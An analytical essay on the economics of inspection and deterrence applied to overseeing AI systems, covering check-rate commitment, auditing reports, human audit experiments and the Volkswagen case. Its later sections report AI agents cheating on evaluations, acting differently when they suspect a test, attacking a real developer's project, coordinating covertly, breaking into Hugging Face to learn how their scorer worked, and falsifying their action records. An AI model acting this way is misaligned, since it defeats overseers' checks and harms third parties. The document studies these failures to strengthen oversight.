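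Agarwal and colleagues note that AI systems that learn by trial and error do not generally converge to the equilibrium, and that their behaviour can cycle instead. They use "incentive" to mean any training signal that makes a behaviour more likely, so the system need not weigh penalties at all. The 20% figure is more useful for showing which payoffs matter than as a forecast.

### Fixing the check rate in advance

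The overseer can escape the cycle by fixing its rate of checking. Suppose it announces that it will check 21% of actions at random, and keeps to this whatever it finds. The system now loses 0.05 on average from each violation, so it complies, and violations fall from 20% to zero. The overseer checks only slightly more often than at the equilibrium, but its loss falls from 2 per action to 0.42, which is the cost of the checks.

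An overseer commits by announcing a checking strategy and sticking to it. Avenhaus and colleagues call this leadership because the inspector moves first. Commitment changes the effect of penalties. If the overseer doubles the penalty spread, it can halve the check rate and the system will still comply, so a heavier penalty saves money.

The 21% is enough only if every check works. A violation stops paying when

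p × d × penalty spread > gain from violating

so effective coverage, p × d, has to exceed the gain divided by the spread. If checks recognise half of violations, the overseer must check more than 40% of actions. False alarms push the figure higher, because a system that may lose its reward anyway has less reason to comply. If checks also wrongly condemn 10% of acceptable actions, the requirement rises to 50%. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, studied leadership with false alarms of this kind and found that announcing plausible procedures still leads to lawful behaviour under reasonable assumptions.

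The coding company's six-minute reviews have an effective coverage of 3%, so they would deter a calculating agent only if the penalty spread were more than 33 times the gain. When the gain exceeds the spread, no amount of checking will deter the agent, and the overseer can prevent harm only by stopping the action. For example, a system that gains 6 from a violation and loses 5 when caught comes out ahead even if it is caught every time.

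The outcome also depends on who commits to the check rate. In the example, the overseer earned 10 per catch and lost nothing when a violation slipped through. Such an overseer would rather commit to checking 19% of actions than 21%. At 19% the system violates every time, and the overseer nets 8 on each action it checks, averaging 1.52 across all actions. At 21% the system stops violating, so the overseer earns nothing and still bears the cost of checking. Andreozzi (2004), in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*, found that the inspection game keeps its counter-intuitive results when the inspector moves first. A company that pays its reviewers or trains its monitors by the number of faults found should not let them set the check rate.

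A commitment to keep checking is hardest to maintain when it works, because months of checks that find nothing look like wasted money. Agarwal and colleagues describe two remedies from economics. An organisation can give the checking to a separately rewarded supervisor, although the supervisor may then collude with whoever is under inspection. It can also occasionally plant violations to test the monitor. In the example, an overseer keeps checking as long as one action in five is worth catching, and planted violations can make up that share even if the system never commits any itself.

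A fixed number of checks creates a further difficulty if the system can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has a few inspections to spread over a longer series of periods and an inspectee who sees each one. With one inspection, ten days, and a penalty equal to the gain from a successful violation, the best plan is to inspect on the first day with probability 1/11. As long as the inspection is unused, the probability rises to 1/10 on the second day, 1/9 on the third, and so on up to 1/3 on the ninth and certainty on the tenth. The inspector cannot know how many violations have already succeeded, but does not need to, because these probabilities do not depend on that number.

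If the inspector commits to this plan, the inspectee obeys the rules as long as an inspection remains, but nothing deters it after the last one. The coding company has the same problem if its agent can tell that the reviewers have finished their 600 checks for the day. To prevent this, the company could hide the count, or save some checks until the day is over and use them on entries drawn from the whole day's log.

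### Using the system's own reports

An overseer can often save money by asking the system what it did and using the answer to decide whether to check. Economists call this problem costly state verification, in which one party knows the facts and the other must pay to learn them. For example, a lender who cannot see a borrower's profits might inspect the books only when the borrower claims to have too little to repay the loan. Agarwal and colleagues trace work on this problem to Townsend (1979) and Border and Sobel (1987), and credit it with showing when an overseer does best to check at random, at a rate that depends on what the informed party reports.

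A coding agent could similarly label each action as routine or risky. The agent would hide a violation by labeling it "routine", so the company needs to check enough routine labels to deter false ones. A false "risky" label only brings the agent more scrutiny.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) works out how to choose such check rates when the people making reports settle on the pattern of behaviour that is worst for the auditor, among those where no one would gain by deviating. In its main example, half the applicants for a benefit are entitled to 1 and half to 2. Anyone can claim 2, but an audit that exposes a false claim reduces the claimant's payoff by 4. At an audit rate of p, a false claim is worth 2 − 4p on average, compared with 1 for an honest one, so the threshold is an audit rate of 25%. As the rate rises past that threshold, applicants switch from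 all claiming 2 to all being honest, and the agency's payoff jumps from about 0.25 to almost 1.9. An agency that saved a few audits by staying just below the threshold would therefore lose most of the payoff it could have had.

The same audit budget can sustain either universal honesty or universal lying. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants and the agency can afford 200 audits. If everyone is honest, only 500 people claim the larger benefit, and the agency can audit 40% of them, which is more than enough to keep applicants honest. If everyone claims it, the agency can audit only 20%, which is too few to deter lying. Das and colleagues prove that with 250 audits or fewer, universal lying can persist whatever policy the agency adopts, while with more, the agency can design a policy that rules it out.

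So promising to check a certain share of reports is a stronger commitment than promising a certain number of checks. This could matter for AI systems because many copies of one model may change their behaviour together, for instance after an update. If an overseer set the number of checks when nearly all the copies behaved well, it would check a smaller share of suspicious reports just as violations rose.

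Das and colleagues also prove that larger penalties or cheaper audits never leave a committed auditor worse off. Sometimes the best policy still tolerates false claims. In one of their simulations, where most people are entitled to the highest benefit, the agency does better to let everyone claim it than to pay for enough audits to expose the few who are not entitled. This partly answers Becker's question about how many offences to permit. The results assume that an audit always reveals a false report, and they leave unreliable audits to future work. An overseer whose reviewers miss half of the false reports they check would probably need a larger budget than these formulas give.

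### Rare checks with enormous stakes

If doubling the penalty halves the checking a committed overseer needs, the overseer could seemingly keep doubling it and check less each time. Becker concluded, in Spengler's summary, that the best deterrence combines the maximum penalty with minimum detection effort.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem when the incentives are payments. A customer buys work from an AI provider and cannot see whether the provider has used a cheaper model. In the paper's simplest example, a good model costs the provider 1 to run and produces work worth 2 to the customer, while a bad model costs nothing to run and produces worthless work. The customer can find out which model was used only by paying 1 for an inspection. A customer who always inspects spends 1 on the inspection and 1 on the provider,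 which leaves no gain from the deal.

Now the customer inspects one piece of work in 100, paying 100 if it is good and nothing otherwise. The provider still expects to earn 1 for each piece of good work, but inspections cost an average of 0.01 per piece, so the customer keeps 0.99. Inspecting one piece in a million and paying a million is better still. The customer can always do better by inspecting less often and paying more for work that passes, so no best contract exists.

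Nobody would sign such a contract, because the customer could not afford the payment when it fell due, and a provider even slightly averse to risk would turn down work that almost never pays. Saig and colleagues examine two restrictions, either of which guarantees that a best contract exists. Under the first, the customer can promise payments but not inspection rates, so the provider will believe that the customer inspects at random only if the customer does equally well with or without an inspection. Under the second, an inspection can lower the payment but never raise it, as when a closer look at code can only find faults.

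The second restriction removes all the benefit of rare checks in the simple example. If the customer inspects half the time, a provider that cheats still collects the full payment the other half. To give the provider enough reason to do good work, the customer has to pay 2 each time, and inspections bring the average cost to 2.5 for work worth 2. Saig and colleagues prove that random inspection can still save money in other cases, but they don't know the maximum saving.

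The training correction in *AI control on the cheap* has a similar limit. When the trainer consults the overseer less often, each correction has to be larger, and averaging out the noise takes more trials.

A more ordinary way to save money is to use a cheap signal to decide when to pay for an expensive one. Saig and colleagues tested this on existing evaluations of OpenAI models. For question answering, the best contract paid for human judgement only when an answer was short, and left the customer 14% better off than the best contract without the option to check selectively. For bug fixing, the best policy depended on the price of a test. When tests were cheap, the customer ran more of them after a perfect first result. At higher prices, the customer ran more only after a complete failure, and eventually ran none. The 14% is specific to this example because the prices and the value of a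 good answer were partly assumed.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues tested their version of the inspection game by training both sides, each a copy of the small coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver either wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor either wrote a single test meant to expose a bug or let the program pass. The solver committed a violation if it wrote a wrong program when it could have declined, so a violation didn't require an intention to deceive.

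Training ran for 80 rounds. Before each round, a controller chose one of eight reward schedules for the two models, favouring schedules that had recently led to good results but still trying the others. The changing incentives were meant to stop either model from settling into a bad habit.

On held-out problems, the share of all responses that were wrong programs fell from 0.619 to 0.286. It ended at 0.608 and 0.598 in two comparison runs with fixed rewards, and at 0.622 when only the solver trained. The final share of 0.286 was 52% below the lowest of these.

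In one of the fixed-reward runs, the auditor had almost stopped auditing by round 46, when it declined to write a test 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues give the explanation that the inspection game would predict, which is that correct programs became more common and the rewards gave the auditor too little reason to keep looking. But at the end of that run, about 60% of responses to held-out problems were still wrong programs, so the auditor still had many errors to catch. The rewards could also have discouraged testing in another way. The auditor earned 1 for a catch, lost 1 for a false alarm and lost 2 for an invalid test, but it lost nothing for declining to test a wrong program. An auditor that often wrote bad tests could therefore have learned to decline regardless of how often the solver's programs were correct.

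The solver trained with changing rewards also declined to answer far more often, and it chose fairly well when to decline. When the researchers forced it to answer every problem, it failed on 86% of those it would have skipped, compared with 58% of all problems. On LiveCodeBench, a separate collection of programming-contest problems, it gave wrong programs for 57% of 400 problems, compared with 84% for one of the fixed-reward runs. But it also solved fewer problems than that run, and it declined so often that it scored below even the original model on the researchers' own scale of outcomes.

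A solver can easily reach a low rate of wrong answers by declining to answer. One trained alone, with a small reward for declining, declined 97.5% of held-out problems and reduced its rate of wrong answers to 1%. Two of the controller's eight schedules rewarded declining more than any of the comparison runs did, and no run used either of them throughout. The results therefore don't separate the effect of changing the rewards from the effect of sometimes rewarding declining more. Agarwal and colleagues also trained each version only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

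The experiment relied on test suites that could easily check whether a program was right, but most work that needs oversight has no such tests. For that work, Agarwal and colleagues propose sending a judge every answer the auditor flags, plus a random share of those it passes. The draw happens after the auditor has decided, and neither model sees it. This prevents the auditor from hiding errors by staying silent, and any miss the judge finds can count against both models. The researchers have not tested the scheme, but they show that it exposes wrong answers at some rate whatever the auditor does. It deters wrong answers only if the judge condemns them often enough, and right ones rarely enough, for the penalty to outweigh the gain.

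## Does occasional checking deter people, and would it deter an AI system?

In the inspection game, a violation is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain. Economists have tested how well this describes people by randomly varying their chance of being audited and measuring how they responded.

### Village roads and tax returns

One such experiment took place in 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village had about $8,800 to spend. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports that the government's audit agency normally examined about 4% of these projects. Olken selected 283 of the villages at random by subdistrict, and officials there learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come.

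To measure theft without relying on the auditors, Olken sent engineers to dig ten holes in each finished road and estimate how much material it contained. He also collected local prices and wages, then compared the estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. His team built four short test roads to learn how much material is lost even without theft.

In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages where an audit was certain. The size of the drop is uncertain, and one way of adjusting for differences between areas reduces it from 8.5 percentage points to 4.8. The threat of an audit seems to have caused most of the drop, since villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than villages still waiting for them.

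A fifth of the money still disappeared when every project faced an audit, because thieves remained unlikely to be punished. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but it was mostly faulty paperwork, such as missing receipts or tender documents, and they almost never had enough evidence to prosecute anyone. Village heads who faced re-election within two years had more to fear from a public audit report, and Olken estimates that only about 6% went missing in their villages.

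Some of the corruption may also have shifted to hiring. The auditors checked the accounts and the road, but not who got the jobs. Relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road in audited villages than in unaudited ones, a large difference given that only 30% of all households had paid work on it. Olken suspects favouritism, but says officials facing an audit might have hired relatives because they trusted them to work well.

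Each audit cost about $335 and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suggests that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might have achieved most of the benefit for much less money. He did not test intermediate audit rates, so the experiment does not show how much deterrence an overseer gets from 6% coverage.

He also tried a cheaper kind of oversight, inviting hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. This reduced missing wages but not missing materials, which were most of the cost. Workers had a personal reason to ask about their own pay, but nobody had much reason to check the materials. Anonymous comment forms reduced the missing money when schools handed them out but not when neighbourhood heads did, apparently because the heads gave them to people who would comment favourably on the project. An AI system could weaken a check in the same way if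 it can influence which of its work is reviewed, or by whom.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a tax experiment on more than 40,000 people in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and none of the others. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The earlier audits and the letters both led people to declare more of the income that only they could report. Neither changed how much they declared of the income that employers and others had already reported to the authority, because almost nobody was hiding any of it.

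For most Danish income, then, a second record served the purpose of an audit at very little cost per person, and the expensive audits mattered for the rest. A coding agent's own account of its work resembles self-reported income. A log that the computer keeps, and that the agent cannot edit, is closer to an employer's report. Overseers can easily use it to check whether the agent ran the tests it says it ran, but not whether the tests were good.

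### Penalties in the laboratory

Neither experiment varied the penalty, so neither tested the inspection game's strangest prediction, that in the long run heavier penalties reduce checking and leave violations unchanged. Rauhut (2009) notes in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* that many field studies have failed to find that heavier punishment reduces crime. The game could explain this, but police forces and courts differ in too many ways for field data to test the explanation reliably.

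In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009), 196 people played the game for money. Half could steal from one another, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. The other half were inspectors, who paid 5 points to inspect someone and received 10 for catching a thief. Thieves who were caught lost 6 points in 15 of the rounds and 25 points in the other 15. Some people started with the low penalty and others with the high one.

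| | Penalty of 6 | Penalty of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts predicted | 50% | 50% |
| Thefts observed | 54–72% | 33–52% |
| Inspections predicted | 83% | 20% |
| Inspections observed | 48–64% | 31–56% |

The observed ranges cover the middle half of rounds in each of the two playing orders. Heavier penalties reduced theft, contrary to the prediction. Inspectors checked less often when the penalty rose, as predicted, but the drop was much smaller than predicted. A penalty of 25 makes theft unprofitable once inspectors check more than 20% of the time, and they were checking about 40% of the time.

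The thieves did not calculate very well either. At the inspection rates they faced, stealing under the high penalty lost them roughly 4 to 7 points on average, but they still stole in a third to a half of their decisions. Under the low penalty, stealing gained them points on average, but they refrained about a third of the time. The higher penalty did reduce stealing, but by less than it would have if they had maximized their points.

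Rauhut and Junker tried to reproduce this with simulated players. Some players simply tracked how often the other side stole or inspected, and then chose the better option. Their choices swung back and forth but averaged out at the predicted rates, so a heavier penalty did not reduce theft. Players whose decisions were about half calculation and half chance came closest to the human results. The researchers acknowledge that this fit depends on the kind of randomness they chose.

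If this explanation is right, penalties deter people partly because human inspectors are slow to check less when violations fall. An automated overseer that adjusted its checking to every change in the violation rate might lose that part of the deterrent effect, and would have to commit to a fixed rate of checking to restore it.

### The test that Volkswagen's cars could recognise

The people inspected in these experiments could not tell in advance which of their actions would escape a check, except for the hiring in Java. Volkswagen, by contrast, installed software in its diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit. The software was in nearly half a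 million cars in the United States, as Yacobucci (2015) reported for Congress, and in 11 million worldwide.

The cars ran clean in the laboratory, so the chance of detection there was zero however many cars the regulator tested. The regulator tested almost no cars on the road.

The ICCT, a research group, found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. It had noticed high emissions from diesel cars in Europe and suspected that European tests were weaker than American ones, so it tested cars in the United States for comparison. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reports that a Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the acceptable level and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW averaged at or below the limit. The group took the results to the regulators.

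Regulators had practical reasons to prefer laboratory tests. A laboratory can run every car through the same sequence of speeds at the same temperature, so results are comparable. On the road, traffic, hills and weather affect the readings, and the measuring equipment has to travel with the car. Some regulators may also not have wanted to check. The campaign group Transport & Environment (2016) argued that national authorities in Europe were protecting their own manufacturers or earning fees from them, and that none had checked cars in real driving before Volkswagen's admission. Italy's authority said that only carmakers did road checks there.

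A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it was adding evaluations to look for such software, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). The European Union made checks in real driving compulsory in every member state and introduced a road test for nitrogen oxides, according to the European Court of Auditors. It also let independent parties run emissions tests. The auditors welcomed the changes but warned that manufacturers might find ways around the new tests and that high costs could limit independent testing, according to EU Reporter (2019). Manufacturers can no longer assume that there will be no road tests, although the price of each test still limits the number.

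Engineers who improve whatever a test measures can also create a gap between test and road emissions, without a device that detects the test. In the 2010s carmakers used loopholes in the test rules to get lower carbon dioxide readings in the laboratory. *EU Auditors Say Real CO2 Emissions From Most Cars Have Not Fallen* (Van Overstraeten, 2024) reported that real emissions from most cars on EU roads were the same in 2024 as twelve years earlier. Training can create a similar gap in an AI system's behaviour if all its checks fall on one recognisable kind of task.

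### What counts as a penalty for an AI system?

The villages in Java responded to an announcement, and most had never seen the auditors when they decided how much rock to buy. An AI system might also respond to a warning in its instructions, but only if it takes the warning into account and has something it wants to keep. A training update, the most common penalty for an AI system, doesn't depend on either condition.

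This is why Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean whatever training reinforces, not conscious calculation. The penalties they have in mind are changes to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, which take effect without the model understanding them. The definition also lets them treat the gain from a violation as a product of training. For example, training on human ratings can favour a plausible wrong answer over an admission of not knowing.

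The arithmetic of deterrence still applies with this changed meaning. If checks during training make a shortcut lose slightly more reward on average than it gains, training will gradually make a coding agent stop taking it. An agent that calculated the same payoffs would also decide not to take it.

The two agents behave differently when the check rate changes after training. If the company stops checking, the calculating agent has a reason to start taking shortcuts as soon as it finds out. The agent that learned only from updates behaves as before until further training changes its weights. For the same reason, announcing that reviewers will now check twice as much won't improve that agent. The company would have to add the extra checks to its training. Even then, an update can only discourage behaviour that appeared in training and that somebody recognised.

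Replacing a model removes its bad behaviour from the company's work, provided the new model does not share it. Replacement is weaker as a deterrent, because a system has to anticipate it and prefer to avoid it, and an agent that is only trying to finish the current task may do neither. If the company replaces models repeatedly, it also selects for models its reviewers like. Depending on how good the reviews are, these will be models that behave well or models whose faults the reviewers do not notice.

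Taking away permissions prevents harm regardless of the system's goals. For example, an agent without access to the live database cannot delete it. But this can take up much of the overseer's time. If the coding company responded to a violation by requiring a six-minute approval for each of 500 more actions a day, the approvals would use 3,000 of its reviewers' 3,600 minutes. A company in that position will be tempted to restore the permissions quickly, and the threat of losing them is less of a deterrent to a system that can foresee this.

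The Volkswagen case suggests that penalties could also target an AI system's developer. Regulators could hope to deter Volkswagen from installing the software in its cars, even though the software itself could not be deterred. A developer that expects fines or lost customers when its model does harm has a reason to pay for better training and more checks. Becker's account of the offender fits such a company better than it fits the model.

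### Many copies, and little to lose

Checking is more effective with AI systems than with people because, when reviewers catch one copy of a model misbehaving, the developer can retrain or withdraw every copy. An auditor who catches a corrupt official in one village does not reform the official in the next.

At the coding company's effective coverage of 3%, a calculating agent that bears its penalty alone will violate unless the penalty is more than 33 times the gain. If 100 copies each violate once and a single detection penalizes all of them, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%, so a penalty of only 1.05 times the gain is enough to deter them. Volkswagen was exposed in the same way. Its cars carried the same kind of software, so road tests of two models were enough to start the case against it.

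The calculation assumes that each copy cares what happens to the others and that the copies do not all share a flaw that reviewers never recognise. If a copy doesn't care about the others, the shared penalty deters it no more than a private one would, although the developer can still correct every copy after catching one. The risk of being caught also did not deter Volkswagen, which sold the cars for seven model years.

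Deterrence is least useful against a system that expects to gain something decisive. The overseer has to catch a violation while it can still impose the penalty. If a violation would let the system block its own retraining, only checks made before that happens can deter it. Suppose the gain is 1, the penalty is 5, and checks always detect violations. If only half the checks come soon enough, the overseer must check more than 40% of actions instead of 20%. A decisive gain would be far larger than 1 and could exceed any available penalty. The human experiments offer little guidance here, because the officials in Java stood to gain only money meant for gravel and had to go on living in the village.

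A system can also have little to lose because it expects to be replaced whatever it does. Suppose the penalty of 5 is the loss of its future use, and there is a 90% chance that the developer will retire it next month regardless. The average penalty for being caught is then only 0.5. If a violation gains it 1, it will commit one even if the overseer checks every action, unless the check stops the action. The same reasoning would explain why audits worked best on village heads with an election coming. An overseer could restore some of the penalty by promising to keep well-behaved models in use for longer, but a developer with a better model ready will rarely want to keep that promise.

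## Have AI systems exploited gaps in checking?

The argument from oversight cost applies only to systems whose behaviour comes to depend on where the gaps in checking are. The claim that AI systems already behave this way could mean three things. The weakest version is that they take shortcuts their graders don't check for, and there is plenty of evidence for that. A stronger version is that they behave differently when they suspect a test. Recent work supports this for some models but doesn't show how large the difference is. The strongest version is that they choose when to misbehave based on how likely they are to be checked. One well-documented incident supports only part of that claim.

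### Shortcuts that the grader does not check

An automatic grader can check every piece of work and still miss the use of forbidden methods. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tests models' hacking skills by having them break into a simulated system and retrieve a "flag", a sequence of letters and numbers. A program can grade every run because comparing the submitted flag with the right one takes almost no effort. But a match shows only that the model has the flag, so a model that found the answer on the internet gets the same mark as one that exploited the intended weakness. The grader has 100% coverage, but its detection probability for a flag obtained by forbidden means is zero, so its effective coverage is also zero. Someone has to read the record of the run to find out how the model got the flag, and that takes far more effort. The coding company relies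 on the same kind of grader whenever it accepts a change because the tests pass.

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes the Institute's search for models that had exploited this gap. The Institute defined cheating as any shortcut that went outside a task's scope or broke its rules. An AI monitor read the full sequence of reasoning and actions in each run and marked where the model had cheated. The researchers revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then tested it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand. The monitor can still miss some cheating, so its counts are lower bounds.

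Every model the Institute tested for cheating tried to cheat in some runs without being prompted. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked computers that were not the target or probed the evaluation software for the answer. One model, given a task that a configuration error had made impossible, ran code on an outside service to try to reach the Institute's evaluation systems and set off a security alert. Staff also read transcripts by hand before the Institute publishes a capability result, and they know of no successful cheating in those results. They can't rule it out, because a cheat that both the monitor and the staff missed would look like an honest success.

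Training can strengthen these habits. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then reviewed millions of earlier training and evaluation runs and found that cheating had become more common during the training that led up to the incident. The agents mostly cheated by looking up answers on public websites or in a program's version history. In one case, an agent had to recreate software it could test but not see. It gained access to the hidden original and copied it, which earned a positive reward, so training reinforced the copying.

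UK AISI compared finished models and found no clear relationship between capability and cheating. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding if cheating depends mainly on what each developer's training happened to reward, which is roughly what UK AISI concluded. Developers can't simply penalise every shortcut because, as OpenAI points out, they often want an agent to find hidden efficiencies.

Asking a model whether it cheated might save an overseer money, but when UK AISI tried this, models did not consistently admit to it. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Often they acknowledged the action but said it was allowed, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding. The reasoning that models wrote as they worked was also unreliable. Many cheated without mentioning it there, and some questioned in writing whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

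A model can cheat in these ways without having looked for a place where nobody checks, and the Institute uses the word "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive. Overseers must still read another transcript for each possible cheat. According to the Institute, this extra work slows its evaluations and can, at worst, invalidate them.

### Noticing a test and acting on it

As of December 2025, UK AISI had found that models could deliberately underperform on tests when told to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). By May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a report for AISI, described evaluation gaming, in which a model identifies a test and changes its behaviour in response, as a growing threat that already put the validity of some audits in doubt. The report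 was based partly on interviews with 25 experts.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), repeats the figure.

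A model can suspect a test and still act as it would have anyway. Anthropic's guidance encourages this by letting its models say that they suspect a test while asking them to behave as if the consequences could be real. The overseer has a problem only if the suspicion changes what the model does, and even then the 96% has to be compared with how often the model suspects a test in real work. Suppose that a model, much like Volkswagen's cars, behaves its best only when it detects signs of a test. If it also suspects a test in 96% of its real work, its test results are a fair guide to how it behaves there. If it suspects one in only 10% of its real work, it will behave its best in nearly every test but rarely afterwards.

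Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to the effect of evaluation awareness on behaviour. For its audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the model's sense of being tested to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% therefore doesn't show how often the model would have misbehaved without that awareness.

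Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse, so it is hard to guess how suspicion will change its behaviour. In July 2026 UK AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a hacking challenge with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real developer's project after stating that the developer was a simulated character in the evaluation.

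Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether that belief explained the attack. They restarted the task in a simulation from just before the attack, with up to 16 edits to the summary of earlier work that the model relied on. The edits suggested or stated that the developer was a real person with no part in the exercise. In separate runs, they gave the model the same summary and simply asked it about the situation.

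After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope, but even with all 16 edits it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in the experiment frequently attacked in situations where they had said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Evidently, a model's answers about its situation do not reliably predict how it will act in that situation.

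The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its reasoning more often raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, and models that raise this possibility generally don't attack. Thinking that its conduct is being assessed tends to restrain a model, even though thinking that the victims are imaginary can give it an excuse for harm. UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether awareness of evaluation or better training explains why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Comparing old and new models can't settle this, because they differ in both awareness and training.

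A cleaner experiment would take one model and change only what it is told about who is watching. OpenAI came close to this in its own tests. According to 凤凰网, agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when OpenAI told them that a monitor was watching. Telling an agent about oversight can therefore change its behavior, but the test measured how much the agents wrote, so it doesn't show whether they would have caused more harm unwatched.

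### The agents that studied their scorer

The break-in at Hugging Face comes closest to being evidence that AI systems adjust their misbehaviour to the checks they expect. In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. Each agent was meant to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what they were trying to achieve.

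Many of the agents had tasks that could not be completed as intended. Within hours, agents on the shared message board had worked out how to produce the correct flag without doing the task. From a paper about ExploitGym, they inferred that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. OpenAI had not set up that check, so the flag alone would have been enough to pass. Not knowing this, the agents spent days trying to make an improper result look legitimate, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to try to find out how the scorer worked.

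METR had an AI model classify the motives that 100 agents expressed in their written reasoning when they joined the attack. The model found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. It judged the main motive to be understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, and it notes that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

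OpenAI's account focuses more on agents looking for solutions. An agent that steals an answer only avoids the work, but one that studies the scorer gathers information about the check, which a system would need before it could choose its behaviour based on the chance of being caught.

At least one agent weighed its chances in writing. It had planned to interfere with the scoring process but gave up the idea because it estimated the risk of ruining its own result at more than 10%, perhaps more than 20%, and the chance of any benefit at less than 5%. It reasoned much like Becker's calculating offender, but the risk it considered was failing the task, not being found out by a human overseer.

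The agents METR studied often wrote about getting past automated security checks, and at least a fifth showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small tests as far as METR could tell. In the cases METR saw, the purpose of altering records was to fool the automatic scorer. METR found only rare, weak signs of agents trying to avoid human notice, and OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

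The evidence supports a limited version of the strongest claim. These agents changed how they cheated because they expected a check. They do not appear to have misbehaved only where they thought nobody was looking.

The check they expected did not improve their behavior either. It seems to have deterred many of them from cheating by simply submitting the flag, but they tried to defeat the check instead, which did far more damage than a few undeserved passes would have done.

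### What the overseers failed to see in time

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team had already noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The company's technical report describes the later events.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | Let the run continue |
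| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, fixed the known faults and resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Nothing that led it to the attack, while agents broke into Hugging Face | Took no action against the attack |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
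| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials | Stopped ExploitGym and informed Hugging Face |

The check worked on 27 June. It covered the right activity, and staff recognised much of what was going on. But the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary, and the leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp what the message board meant. Even an effective coverage of 100% would not have helped. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two weeks later, OpenAI was not aware that its agents were attacking another company. Higher coverage would have helped then. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it to its own agents.

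OpenAI's automated monitoring of agents' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work, which left a gap for research runs like these. The company calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but it is easier to catch an incident after studying it. There is no sign that the agents chose these runs because nobody was reading their reasoning, since OpenAI had assigned them to the runs.

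Checking was expensive for the investigators too. METR's team had six days with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read. Even if each transcript were only that long, one person would have needed more than 30 working years to read them all. The team instead had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing credit, or about $300 per transcript.

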